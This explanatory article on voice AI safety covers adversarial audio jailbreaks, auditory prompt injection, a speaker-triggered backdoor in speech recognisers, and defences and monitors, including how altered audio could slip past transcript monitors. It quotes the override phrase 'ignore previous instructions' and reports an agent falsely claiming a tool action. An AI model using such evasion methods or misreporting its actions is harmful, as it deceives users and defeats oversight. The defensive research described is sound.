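Two reviewers looked for the first critical error in 91 failed calls. They attributed 29 failures to faulty reasoning, 26 to transcription, and only five to the agent failing to detect the customer or respond. In one call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address when it had never used the tool. Interruptions may cause failures by making a long task harder to keep track of, but the study does not test that.

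The simulated customers were more patient than real people, and the tools returned results instantly, so the test cannot show what happens when a caller says "no, Sunday" while the agent is already booking Saturday. *DuplexWorld* (2026) is broader, with 3,825 scored conversations that include navigation help as well as customer service.

### What full-duplex models change

GPT-Live, the default voice in ChatGPT since July 2026, has no separate turn detector in its audio path. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI in six months* that sound flows into and out of the voice model continuously, while a larger model such as GPT-5.5 handles harder questions and tools in the background. The voice model can use the user's words, their tone and whatever they say next to decide whether to speak. If it starts too early, it can stop when the user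 keeps talking.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that OpenAI found people preferred GPT-Live-1 to the older voice mode in 75.7% of comparisons. That figure covers the whole experience, so it doesn't measure how often the new model cuts people off or responds to a television. Listening while speaking doesn't guarantee good judgement, as Moshi's results show. It also makes mistakes harder to diagnose. A developer can lengthen the silence limit in a turn detector, but *TurnBench* notes that full-duplex models expose no direct turn-taking decisions to inspect or adjust.

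The rest of ChatGPT, including some of its safety systems, still needs a conversation divided into messages. Uberti and Malkani describe a server that builds these messages from partial transcripts and timing. The newest message is provisional, and its text, timing and speaker can all change as more sound arrives. The server makes it final only when one side has been speaking for long enough. The speaker labels distinguish the user from the assistant, but they don't show whether the voice on the user's side belongs to someone else.

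This matters for the booking agent because OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September 2026, and they can connect it to their own tools, as OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes. The caller can now keep talking while the booking goes through in the background. If the agent acts on a provisional message, the system may revise the words or the speaker label a moment later. Waiting for the final version would help, but it would slow the call and not catch a bystander whom the system had labelled as the user. It is safer to let the tool place only a temporary hold, read the day and time back, and complete the booking after the caller confirms it, with an easy way to cancel in case someone else said "yes".

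## Audio altered to mislead a model

Adversarial audio is sound that someone has altered on purpose to make a model respond wrongly, whereas noise, accents and interruptions mislead a model by accident. The model might produce a false transcript, answer a request it should refuse, or take an action the user never asked for.

Let x be a recording, in the form of a list of samples between −1 and 1, and let δ be a change added to it. In the standard definition, the attacker looks for the δ that makes the model's error as large as possible without moving any sample by more than a limit ε:

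maximise error(model(x + δ)), subject to |δ(t)| ≤ ε for every sample t

An attacker who wants one particular response maximises the probability of that response instead.

The limit is meant to keep the change quiet, but it only roughly predicts what a listener hears. If speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1 and every sample moves by 0.02, the signal-to-noise ratio is 14 decibels, and the change is audible in a quiet recording. Listeners can miss smaller changes, or changes that coincide with louder sounds of similar frequency. Some attacks don't use the limit and instead add a separate stretch of noise before or after the request, which a listener may hear but mistake for interference.

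### Why a small change can have a large effect

An audio encoder combines thousands of samples into each vector. Suppose one number in its output were a weighted sum of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound, with each weight either +w or −w. Random noise that moves each sample up or down by ε mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the sum by about √16,000 × εw, or 126εw. If an attacker instead moves each sample up by ε where its weight is positive and down by ε where it is negative, the shifts add up to 16,000εw, which is about 126 times the effect at the same loudness. For small changes, a real encoder behaves roughly like a weighted sum.

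Ordinary training does little to prevent this. The encoder learns from natural recordings, where such coordinated patterns almost never occur, so its errors on them go uncorrected. Nothing in this training pushes it to ignore the same sounds that human hearing ignores, either.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, a paper about a defence, express the relationship as a bound:

change in the encoder's output ≤ L × total change in the spectrogram

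L is the encoder's sensitivity near a given recording. The total is the sum of the changes at every altered point, so it can be large even when each change is tiny. A small ε therefore limits the effect only if L is also small. Jin and colleagues argue that L is moderate for the frequency bands they alter, but do not measure it.

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of random and deliberate changes to the audio of 246 harmful requests. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni gave no unsafe answers with random noise of up to about 0.1 per sample. When the changes were computed from the models' weights and limited to 0.05, Qwen2-Audio complied with 79% of the requests and LLaMA-Omni with 92%.

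Those two figures probably overstate the harm, because any reply that opened with agreement counted as a success. Qwen2-Audio, for example, agreed to write a book promoting illegal drugs but then summarised *The Great Gatsby* instead. The altered recordings were also somewhat unclear. Whisper's word error rate on them ranged from 6% to 17% across the eight categories of request, compared with at most 4% for the random noise. It often got the most sensitive words wrong.

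### What the attacker has

The most powerful attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each sample in the audio affects the response. Anyone can do this with an open model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that sounds hidden in ordinary media can carry instructions to open models, with average success rates of 79% to 96% across 13 models.

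A company that keeps its weights secret may still be vulnerable if it builds its product on an open model. Futurism reports that the attack worked on products from Microsoft and Mistral for this reason. Microsoft responded that the researchers had tested the model directly, whereas developers can add further protections to an application. That is a fair point about the test, but it leaves those protections up to the developers.

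An attacker without the model's weights can still send many versions of a request and keep the one that works. In the ten-model comparison by Feng and colleagues, the average attack success rate rose from 7.1% to 45.8% when the attacker could try different languages, accents, emotions and speaking rates. A service can limit repeated attempts or look for near-identical requests from one account. The attacker can send far fewer requests to the service by preparing the audio on an open model and hoping that it also misleads the target. The audio may be more likely to mislead both models if they share a component, as Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni share Whisper's encoder.

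An attacker without the model's weights or an account might still play audio through a loudspeaker near someone else's device. One broadcast could reach many devices, and limits on a user's account would not stop it. But audio that works as a file may fail when played aloud. Reflections in the room mix each value of the perturbation δ with its neighbours, and background noise can cover some of the detail. The loudspeaker may not reproduce some frequencies, and the device's noise suppression or compression can remove others. These changes may ruin a finely tuned δ even though the speech survives, because speech patterns are large and redundant.

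Jin and colleagues' tests give some idea of how fragile these attacks are, although they altered files and did not play them through air. Adding faint random noise to recordings that ended with an adversarial segment cut the attack success rate from 86.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 78.1% to 54.8% on LLaMA-Omni. An attacker can also allow for distortion in advance, and Feng and colleagues cite work that did so to make attacks hold up better in physical settings. Developers should therefore not rely on room acoustics to disrupt an attack. If a user uploads a video for the assistant to summarise, any altered audio in the file reaches the model without being played through a room.

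The last kind of attacker tampers with the model before anyone uses it. Researchers at Imperial College London report in *You Are the Trigger* (2026) that a speech recogniser altered during fine-tuning can work normally for most people but produce the attacker's chosen output when a specific person speaks. The attacker does not need to alter the audio, so removing added signals from the input gives no protection.

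This threat matters most to organisations that run a recogniser fine-tuned by someone else. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* reports that further training on ordinary clean audio almost eliminated the behaviour in Whisper, even without recordings of the targeted person, but a Qwen audio model kept much of it. The tampered Whisper also made nearly twice as many transcription errors as the original on one standard test, so comparing a model with its original version might reveal a problem. The study covered only five targets, all celebrities, and results varied between training runs. For voice agents that can move money, Help Net Security recommends confirming payments through another channel, which would help no matter what caused a false transcript.

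### A 2026 evaluation of fairness, safety and security

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* tested Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal on plain requests and varied voices, and Qwen2-Audio alone on deliberately altered audio. Its safety test used 1,400 harmful requests, 100 in each of 14 categories, in a single synthetic American voice. A language model judged whether each reply showed that the tested model had understood the request. The researchers scored safety only on replies that did, so that a failure to understand would not count as safe behavior.

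Phi-4 refused 50% of the requests it understood and gave risky or harmful answers to 10%. Qwen2-Audio refused 46% and gave risky or harmful answers to 11%. Nearly all the remaining replies were harmless answers, such as general advice. The rates varied widely by subject. Qwen2-Audio's rate of unsafe answers was 4.6% on controversial topics and 21.4% on drug abuse. Qwen2-Audio scored about 31% and Phi-4 about 22% on the paper's measure of how much safety worsened between text and audio.

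For the security test, the researchers altered recordings within a limit of ε = 0.02, using one method that changes the recording in a single step and a stronger one that takes many small steps. These are the average differences between Qwen2-Audio's replies to altered and clean recordings, across ordinary questions and six harmful categories:

| Measure | Single step | Many steps |
|---|---:|---:|
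| Change in reply length (words or tokens) | −49 | −79 |
| Similarity in meaning to the original reply (1 = identical) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Change in tone score | +0.10 | +0.09 |

The replies also took longer to arrive. The paper concludes that the model mostly preserved meaning under attack, and that the attacks mainly affected the speed, length and tone of its replies.

This is weak evidence of security, because the researchers designed the changes to mislead wav2vec2, a separate speech recogniser, and then played the results to Qwen2-Audio. This tested only an attacker who lacks the model's weights and does not adjust the audio after seeing its answers. Djanibekov and colleagues got Qwen2-Audio to comply with most harmful requests by using its own weights, a larger limit on the changes and a specific target response.

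The security test results also omit the share of unsafe answers, so they would not show whether a reply that stayed similar in meaning had changed from cautious to harmful. A similarity of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two replies to the same clean recording would be. The tone results are even less reliable, because the automated judge agreed with a human rater on only 64% of the tone labels in the security sample. The two agreed 96% of the time on whether the model had understood.

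### Training on attacks and adding noise

Luo and colleagues describe research on attacks as advanced and defences as limited and reactive. One established approach is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the model while training it and teach it to respond correctly anyway:

choose the weights that minimise the average of [ the largest error over all δ with |δ(t)| ≤ ε ]

Finding a strong perturbation δ takes several passes through the model for every training example. With ten search steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as it would without the search. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used synthesised harmful requests and found that this training made one small system safer than standard safety training did, but they consider the extra computation an obstacle to wider use.

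Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who knows the model, because the training recalculates δ as the weights change. But it covers only the types and maximum size of change that developers choose. A model trained on changes within 0.02 could still fail at 0.05, or when an attacker adds a separate segment of noise. Ordinary safety training offers even less assurance. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) describes fine-tuning meant for plain harmful questions and warns that adversarial audio may still be a risk.

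Adding random noise takes much less computation. Adversarial changes depend on many small values working together, so a little noise can break the pattern while leaving the words intelligible. Djanibekov and colleagues compared adding noise with several other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The table shows how often the attacks still worked and how much each defence reduced performance on harmless audio. Answer quality is rated from 1 to 10.

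| Defence | Attacks that still worked (%) | Word error rate, clear speech (%) | Word error rate, harder speech (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 79.5 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 6.77 |
| Light random noise | 2.4 | 7.3 | 21.3 | 5.96 |
| Heavy random noise | 4.1 | 27.9 | 58.1 | 5.25 |
| Noise removal | 0.8 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 6.28 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 3.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 6.80 |
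| Fixed shift to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 0.0 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 5.97 |

Light noise stopped nearly all the attacks but quadrupled the word error rate on harder speech, so a service that used it would work worse for people whose speech the model already struggles to understand. Shifting a few encoder neurons (last row) stopped every attack but also destroyed the model's ability to transcribe speech. Usefulness needs to be measured too, because the scoring program looked for phrases of agreement and so counted meaningless replies as safe.

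### Changing the model's internal activations

Patching, the method that Djanibekov and colleagues recommend, replaces the activations of the neurons that an attack disturbs most. For each neuron i, they compare its activation A on a clean recording with its activation on the altered version, averaged over the N positions in the sequence:

sensitivity of neuron i = (1/N) × Σ |A(altered) − A(clean)|

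They rank the neurons by this score. When a new recording arrives, the system gives the most sensitive neurons the values they would have had on a clean copy and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

A real system that receives an altered recording does not have the clean original, so it has to make an approximate copy with a noise-removal program. Djanibekov and colleagues used such copies when they measured usefulness, but used the true clean recordings when they measured how many attacks patching stopped. The low attack success rates and the high answer quality in the patching rows therefore come from different set-ups, and a real system might not achieve both. Patching also triples the amount of inference, not counting the noise removal.

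ALMGuard uses the attacker's own technique for defence. Jin and colleagues searched for one fixed pattern that makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests when added to any spectrogram. To avoid damaging ordinary speech, they scored each frequency band by how strongly it affected refusals relative to transcription:

score = effect on refusal / (effect on transcription + a small constant)

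For most models, the alterations were limited to the 48 highest-scoring of 128 bands. On Qwen2-Audio, altering all 128 raised the word error rate from 6.9% to 26.9%, while altering only the top 48 raised it to 8.7%.

They tested the pattern on four open models, along with simpler defences. The table shows average attack success rates. "Example refusals" means putting two written examples of refusals in the prompt.

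| Attack | No defence (%) | Random noise (%) | Example refusals (%) | ALMGuard (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Noise mixed into the request | 68.5 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 7.8 |
| Noise after the request | 53.5 | 15.0 | 22.3 | 4.6 |
| Noise before the request | 29.3 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 1.9 |
| Request reworded by a language model | 39.1 | 35.5 | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| Request reworded to be persuasive | 41.2 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 36.0 |

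ALMGuard was the best of these defences against attacks in the sound, but it was much less effective against attacks in the wording. Random noise also did little against reworded requests, presumably because they had no delicate pattern to disrupt. A developer would need a separate defence against attacks in the wording.

The pattern lowered answer quality from 6.25 to 5.69 on Qwen2-Audio but raised it slightly on Lyra-Base. On Qwen2.5-Omni, Jin and colleagues had to alter all 128 bands to get any protection against reworded requests, and quality fell from 7.26 to 6.02. They call the losses acceptable, but a drop of more than a point out of ten would be noticeable in a product. Neither of their usefulness measures covers how often the model refuses harmless requests, which is an important omission for a pattern designed to encourage refusals.

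A newer defence, described in *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), reads a model's middle layers and switches on extra safety components only if it detects a risk. *AEGIS* found that these layers still held information about a request's risk during successful attacks, but that the later layers failed to turn it into a refusal. Across six models and three benchmarks, the defence cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, with what the paper describes as a marginal increase in refusals of harmless requests. Gemini 3 Flash's handling of credentials fits the same pattern of detecting a risk without refusing, since it identified nearly all of them as sensitive and disclosed most of them anyway.

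Methods from text models may not work as well on audio. *SARSteer*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that steering a model towards refusal with a direction taken from text fails on audio, because text and audio produce very different activations. Foo and Lee found almost the opposite in Qwen2.5-Omni, where a direction computed from typed requests had nearly the full effect on spoken ones. However, they removed the direction to weaken refusals, which is a different intervention from adding it to strengthen them. A developer would have to check whether a text direction works on each model.

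### When the attacker knows about the defence

Most of these results assume that the attacker prepared the audio for an undefended model. Once a defence is public, an attacker can prepare audio for the defended model instead.

On LLaMA-Omni, the attack that adds noise after the request succeeded 78.1% of the time with no defence and 2.9% of the time with ALMGuard. To their credit, Jin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the protective pattern and designed the audio around it. That attack succeeded about two-thirds of the time, so most of the protection was lost. Jin and colleagues still describe this as strong robustness because attacks on the other defences succeeded more than 70% of the time. With some simple defences, such as smoothing the sound, the informed attack succeeded more often than the original attack, possibly because audio designed to survive smoothing is sturdier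 in general.

ALMGuard also comes with a theoretical guarantee:

risk on new attacks ≤ risk on training attacks + √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

Risk here is an average loss between 0 and 1, n is the number of training examples and 1 − α is the confidence level. Jin and colleagues trained on 50 recordings with three attacks each, or 150 examples, so the added term is about 0.11 at 95% confidence. The guarantee requires that new attacks come from the same population as the training examples, and that the pattern was fixed before anyone looked at those examples. Neither condition holds, because an informed attacker chooses the attack after seeing the pattern, and the researchers used the examples to choose the pattern.

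Djanibekov and colleagues tested their defence on altered recordings that came from attacks on the unpatched model, so the attacker they call highly capable had full access to the model but did not know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it would look for a change that survives noise removal, in which case the supposedly clean copy would carry the attack into the patched neurons. Similarly, AEGIS's result on three benchmarks doesn't show how it would handle audio designed to hide the risk from the middle layers as well as to prevent a refusal.

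To find out whether a defence works, a tester would have to attack the complete system, including any noise removal, for as long as they attacked the undefended model. They would also need to report the benign refusal rate and word error rate for the same configuration. A company can make attacks harder by keeping its weights and defences private, but developers who release an open model have to assume that attackers will study both.

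## Monitoring the transcript

Most defences against adversarial audio change the model or the sound that reaches it. A monitor can check the model's inputs and outputs without changing either, so a developer can use the same monitor with several models. In the most common design, a speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech and a text classifier labels the transcript as acceptable or not.

### From speech to a blocked request

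Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, describe a monitor that checks both words and sounds. Its text component, TextGuard, shows how a transcript monitor works:

transcript = recogniser(sound)

scores = classifier(transcript)

The recogniser is Whisper Large V3. The classifier is a version of Gemma 3, a small open language model from Google, with an extra layer that produces a score between 0 and 1 for each category of risk. The 15 categories include fraud, privacy, harassment and self-harm, and a sixteenth label marks safe text. The system compares the scores with thresholds. It can block a request or send it for review when a score crosses a threshold, and a rule can require several scores to cross at once.

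Suppose a user asks "How do I get into my ex's bank account?" The classifier might score this 0.7 for fraud, 0.2 for privacy and close to zero for everything else. With a threshold of 0.5, the fraud score is high enough to block the request.

Kang and colleagues trained the classifier to pick one label for each text. If the thresholds apply directly to the resulting probabilities, a high score in one category leaves less for the others. "Criminal" and "Illegal" are separate labels, so a request that fits both could score 0.45 on each and pass, even though the classifier gave "safe" a probability of at most 10%. A developer could avoid this by also requiring a minimum score for "safe".

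A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Kang and colleagues varied all of AudioGuard's thresholds, including those for sounds. Average accuracy was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, but 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9.

### Why developers started with text

Companies that ran text chatbots already had most of what they needed to monitor speech: written policies, classifiers trained to apply them and labelled examples to test the classifiers. Adding a speech recogniser made all of this usable for speech. *Seamless* (2023), a paper on speech translation, used the text tool ETOX to look for toxic language because ETOX covered 200 languages, more than any alternative.

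Labelled audio is much scarcer than labelled text. Training one model to judge words and sounds together requires recordings labelled for both, which Kang and colleagues describe as expensive to collect at scale. They could train TextGuard on text, using a method from an earlier text-only safety dataset. Human reviewers can also search and read a transcript quickly when a user complains about a block.

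*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes transcript monitoring as the traditional approach and notes that text classifiers are known to be biased against minority groups. A transcript monitor inherits that bias, in addition to any bias from the speech recogniser.

### The checks on GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, it ran its existing moderation model over transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's. If either contained harmful language in certain high-severity categories, the system blocked the output. OpenAI also adapted some of its text filters for copyrighted material to work on voice conversations.

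OpenAI thought erotic and violent speech could be more harmful aloud than in writing, but the card describes checking only the user's input for it. If an innocently worded request led the model to say something violent, this check would miss it, unless the content was severe enough for the other check to catch. The card also describes the trigger for the block inconsistently, as a request for erotic or violent content in one place and as any prompt containing such language in another. Under the second rule, the system could cut off someone describing an assault they had suffered.

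The card reports precision and recall for the classifier that checked GPT-4o's voice, but not for the transcript checks. The card is also out of date. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-Live says the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation, but doesn't specify whether those checks use transcripts, sound or both.

Developers who build on OpenAI's voice models can add their own transcript check. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes one that runs after each spoken turn and can look for blocked phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the transcript of a user's turn may arrive after the model has started to reply. LiteLLM therefore turns off automatic replies so that the model cannot answer before the check has run.

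### What the words leave out

A transcript monitor has to give the same score to any two recordings with the same transcript. Suppose 100 people use identical words to ask a shopping assistant to order a bottle of wine, and five of them are children. The monitor can only block all 100 requests or none. Blocking them all gives 100% recall but only 5% precision, while blocking none misses every child. A better classifier would not help, because the speaker's apparent age is not in the text.

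Tone is missing from the transcript for the same reason. *Seamless* points out that intonation and emotion can make speech toxic even when the words are not. Someone who says "I'm fine, don't worry about me" while sobbing may need help, but the transcript reads like reassurance. Kang and colleagues include gunfire, screams and breaking glass or doors among the sounds a monitor might need to detect, but these sounds produce no transcript for a text classifier to score.

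The missing sound can also cause false alarms. *AOR-Bench* (2026) consists of requests whose words look harmful but whose background sounds make them harmless. For example, a text classifier might flag "He's behind the door, shoot him" even though the sounds of a video game would show that it is harmless. *AOR-Bench* checked that its cases were harmless by having several language models judge the spoken words together with a written description of the background. A transcript monitor gets only the words, so it is likely to block many of these requests even if the recogniser makes no mistakes.

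In these cases, the sound holds information missing from the transcript about whether a request is harmful, which is an example of Billa's acoustic surplus. The surplus is probably small for most requests, since someone asking how to break into a bank account usually has to say so in words.

### When the recogniser loses the decisive word

If the recogniser drops "ex's" from the earlier request, the transcript reads "How do I get into my bank account?" That is only one error in nine words, but the classifier now receives an ordinary customer question. A recogniser can also transcribe noise or silence as a harmful phrase, and the monitor may then block someone who never said it.

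Noise lowers recall in the same way as an accent that the recogniser handles badly. Suppose noise makes the recogniser garble the decisive phrase in 20% of harmful requests, the monitor always misses those, and the classifier catches 95% of the rest. Recall is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. Of every 100 harmful requests, the monitor misses 20 because of the recogniser and four because of the classifier. Improving the classifier from 95% to 99% would raise recall to 79%, while halving the number of garbled phrases would raise it to 85.5%. A developer who tested the classifier only on clean text would measure 95% recall and might work on the wrong component.

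These numbers are illustrative, and it is pessimistic to assume that the classifier misses every request with a garbled phrase, because other words often reveal what the speaker wants. If the classifier caught 40% of the garbled requests from context, recall would be 84%.

Billa's experiments suggest that context often helps. When he replaced Whisper's large version with a much less accurate small one, the cascade sorted news items by topic just as accurately (85.0%) and was only slightly worse at judging sentiment (87.8% instead of 88.5%). With the large version, even loud babble lowered the cascade's accuracy by at most 4.2 points.

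But news stories usually contain several clues to their topic, whereas a harmful request may depend on one word. Billa also found examples where one wrong word mattered. In a question about "a mountie at a subway", the recogniser wrote "Amante" for "mountie", which removed the only clue that the answer was Toronto. Of the sentiment examples that both Ultravox and its matching cascade got wrong, 66% had a flawed transcript. None of these tasks involved harmful requests, so the results don't measure how often noise would hide a harmful phrase from a monitor.

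A slammed door that hides a word from one recogniser will probably hide it from a second, so checking both transcripts would probably raise recall less than it would if their errors were independent. If each recogniser independently garbled 20% of decisive phrases, both would fail on only 4%, and checking both transcripts would give a recall of about 91%. Blocking a request when either transcript looks harmful would also add false alarms.

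### When the monitor and the model disagree

If a cascade's transcript drops "ex's", the monitor lets the request through, but the text model receives the same harmless question and explains how to log in. The error is dangerous with an audio-language model, which may still interpret the original question correctly when the monitor has passed the harmless version.

OpenAI's Realtime models take in audio directly, and a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech. OpenAI's developer documentation says this transcript may differ from the model's interpretation and calls it a "rough guide". OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example from an insurance call, in which the transcript read "I had otoo accident" but the model correctly replied about an auto accident. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users describe the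 same problem with Google's voice models. One said that Gemini correctly answered a complaint about broken wifi while displaying a completely wrong transcript. These anecdotes don't show how often the transcript differs from the model's interpretation.

Billa's comparison of audio-language models with matching cascades gives a rough idea of how well a transcript reflects what a model understood. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Ultravox and its cascade scored 0.93 on news topics. Qwen2-Audio and its cascade scored 0.54 on sentiment, which means they gave the same answer roughly 77% of the time if positive and negative answers were about equally common. Some of the disagreements would come from differences in reasoning rather than in what each system understood. Still, a transcript is probably a better guide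 to what Ultravox understood than to what Qwen2-Audio did.

An attacker could look for audio that the model understands and the recogniser gets wrong. In the tests by Djanibekov and colleagues, Whisper often got the most sensitive words in the altered recordings wrong, which are the words a transcript monitor needs. Other attacks leave the request easy to transcribe, such as a burst of noise after a sentence, which may stop the model from refusing. TextGuard correctly classified every item in AdvWave, a set of adversarial audio attacks. This result is encouraging, but a test made up of attacks gives little information about false alarms, and the attackers had not designed the audio to defeat TextGuard.

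One way to reduce the mismatch is to have the voice model write the transcript itself. OpenAI's 2025 guide shows how to do this with a second request, outside the conversation, that tells the model to transcribe the user's last turn word for word. In OpenAI's examples, this costs three to five times as much as a separate recogniser if the model processes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it processes the whole conversation. OpenAI presents the method as a way to get better transcripts, not as a safety measure.

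The second request is a new run of the model with different instructions, so the transcript may still not reflect how the model interpreted the audio when it replied. The monitor also becomes less independent of the model, because audio that causes the model to answer a harmful request might also cause it to write a harmless transcript.

Checking the reply as well, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, avoids some of these problems. The model's own speech has no street noise behind it and is easier to transcribe. In the earlier example, the input check missed 24 of 100 harmful requests. If the model answered all 24 and the output check caught 90% of the answers, only two or three would get through. But some harmful answers, such as "Yes, two of those would be enough," look innocent on their own, and a monitor can't recognize them without the question.

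### Training the classifier on recognition errors

A text classifier learns from correctly spelled, punctuated sentences, but a monitor gives it transcripts with missing punctuation and wrong words. To reduce this mismatch, Kang and colleagues trained TextGuard on flawed transcripts. They had a speech synthesiser read labelled text aloud, transcribed the audio with a recogniser, and kept the original labels. If "drain my ex's account" came back as "drain my exes a count", it would still be labelled fraud, and the classifier would learn to recognise the request in that form.

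The appendix to *AudioGuard* compares TextGuard with and without this step on two parts of AudioSafetyBench, Kang and colleagues' benchmark. Accuracy is the share of clips whose words TextGuard correctly judged safe or unsafe. With the step, it rose from 90.2% to 93.6% on the main set of spoken clips, and from 93.2% to 95.9% on a set of test attacks made with the voice generator ElevenLabs. The step reduced errors by more than a third on both sets.

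The gain may be smaller outside the benchmark. Kang and colleagues tested the classifier on text that had been through the same speech synthesis and recognition as the training data, so the errors in the two sets were probably similar. A recogniser makes different mistakes when it transcribes speech from a noisy kitchen or a speaker with severe dysarthria. The method also cannot restore a word that is missing from the transcript. If a recogniser turns "bomb" into "balm" and the training label stays the same, the classifier may learn to flag people who ask about lip balm. Accuracy combines missed requests and false alarms, so the comparison cannot show whether this happened.

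TextGuard compares well with much larger models that receive the audio directly. The table shows how often each model correctly judged a clip's content.

| Test set | TextGuard (%) | Gemini 3 (%) | GPT-Audio (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AudioSafetyBench, spoken clips | 93.6 | 93.4 | 84.6 |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs clips | 95.9 | 90.2 | 87.6 |
| Nemotron-Audio | 86.2 | 72.3 | 60.5 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 89.5 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
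| Omni-SafetyBench | 84.9 | 84.9 | 91.6 |
| AdvWave | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |

TextGuard had an advantage on AudioSafetyBench because it was trained on the benchmark's own categories, while the other models only had them listed in a prompt. Kang and colleagues also kept an unsafe clip only if ordinary transcript moderation had failed to flag it. TextGuard's high score on those clips suggests that the words often contained enough information to flag them, and that the ordinary classifiers missed them because they had learned different policies.

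Some figures in *AudioGuard* conflict. On Nemotron-Audio, the full system judged both sound and content correctly for 91.3% of clips, but TextGuard judged content correctly for only 86.2%. Both can't be true of the same clips, because the first figure counts only clips whose content the system judged correctly. The ElevenLabs results have a similar problem, with scores of 89.0% for sound and content combined and 79.0% for sound alone. The paper doesn't explain these differences, so small gaps between systems in these results deserve little weight.

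### From English to other languages

Kang and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained only on English examples would work in other languages. They translated 1,350 of the benchmark's items into each of 16 languages with Google Translate and turned the translations into speech. They then compared TextGuard with the Gemma model it started from, using F1, which combines precision and recall:

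F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Language | Before training | After English-only training |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 0.657 | 0.862 |
| French | 0.547 | 0.692 |
| Spanish | 0.523 | 0.689 |
| Chinese | 0.462 | 0.621 |
| Arabic | 0.431 | 0.584 |
| Hindi | 0.415 | 0.562 |
| Average of all 16 other languages | 0.473 | 0.620 |

The score rose in all 17 languages, including English, with similar gains of 0.13 to 0.17 in the other 16. Gemma had presumably learned enough from multilingual text to apply what it learned in English to other languages. This is useful for developers who cannot collect labelled examples in every language. However, English gained the most, so its lead over the average of the other languages grew from 0.18 to 0.24.

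The scores outside English are also low in absolute terms. The English part of the benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items for judging content, and a monitor that blocked everything in such a set would have an F1 of 0.67 (50% precision and 100% recall). If the translated sets are balanced in the same way and F1 measures only safe against unsafe, TextGuard beat that score in only three of the 16 languages (French, Spanish and German). The paper does not specify either point.

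The results also cannot separate the classifier's mistakes from the recogniser's. *Seamless* notes that recognisers are less reliable in some languages than in others, so part of TextGuard's low score in Hindi may come from transcripts that lost the original meaning. Scoring the classifier on the original written translations as well would show how much each component lowered the score.

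## Monitoring the sound itself

The transcript monitor in the earlier example catches 76 of every 100 harmful requests and misses 24, mostly because of noise. A developer could add a monitor that works on the sound and block a request when either monitor raises an alarm. If the sound monitor catches 60% of harmful requests, and its misses are independent of the transcript monitor's, it also catches 60% of the remaining 24:

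combined recall = 1 − (1 − 0.76) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.904

Recall rises to 90.4%. The gain is smaller if the same noise makes both monitors fail, and how likely that is depends on how the sound monitor works. The sound monitor can be a small classifier for one narrow task, a large audio-language model that evaluates the whole recording, or a system that combines scores for the sound with scores for the transcript.

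### Small classifiers

The best-documented sound monitor in a commercial product is the one OpenAI built for GPT-4o in 2024. In testing, GPT-4o had occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few approved voices, then added a classifier as a backstop. While GPT-4o generated speech, the classifier compared the voice with the approved one and stopped the output if they didn't match.

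OpenAI does not explain how the classifier made the comparison. A common method uses a speaker encoder, a network that turns a clip into a vector so that clips of the same person get similar vectors. If a is the vector for the approved voice and b the vector for the generated speech, then:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the voice is the same, and the system raises an alarm when the result falls below a threshold. The words have little effect on the vector, so the check doesn't need a transcript.

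OpenAI reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 for English, and 0.95 and 1.0 for other languages. The test clips included other approved voices, voices the model had copied from the prompt, and recordings of people. The recall figure covers "meaningful deviations" from the approved voice, but the card does not specify how large a deviation must be to count.

The precision figure is hard to apply to real use because the card does not give the proportion of test clips with a wrong voice. If half of the clips had one, the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal clips. In a product where only one clip in 1,000 has a wrong voice, it would then raise about 42 false alarms for every correct alarm, and its precision would be about 2%. OpenAI acknowledged that its system disconnected more conversations than necessary outside English.

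This classifier checked for voice imitation and could not detect the effects of noise. If a noisy recording had led GPT-4o to answer a dangerous request in an approved voice, the classifier would not have stopped the answer, and neither would the filters OpenAI built to block music in GPT-4o's output.

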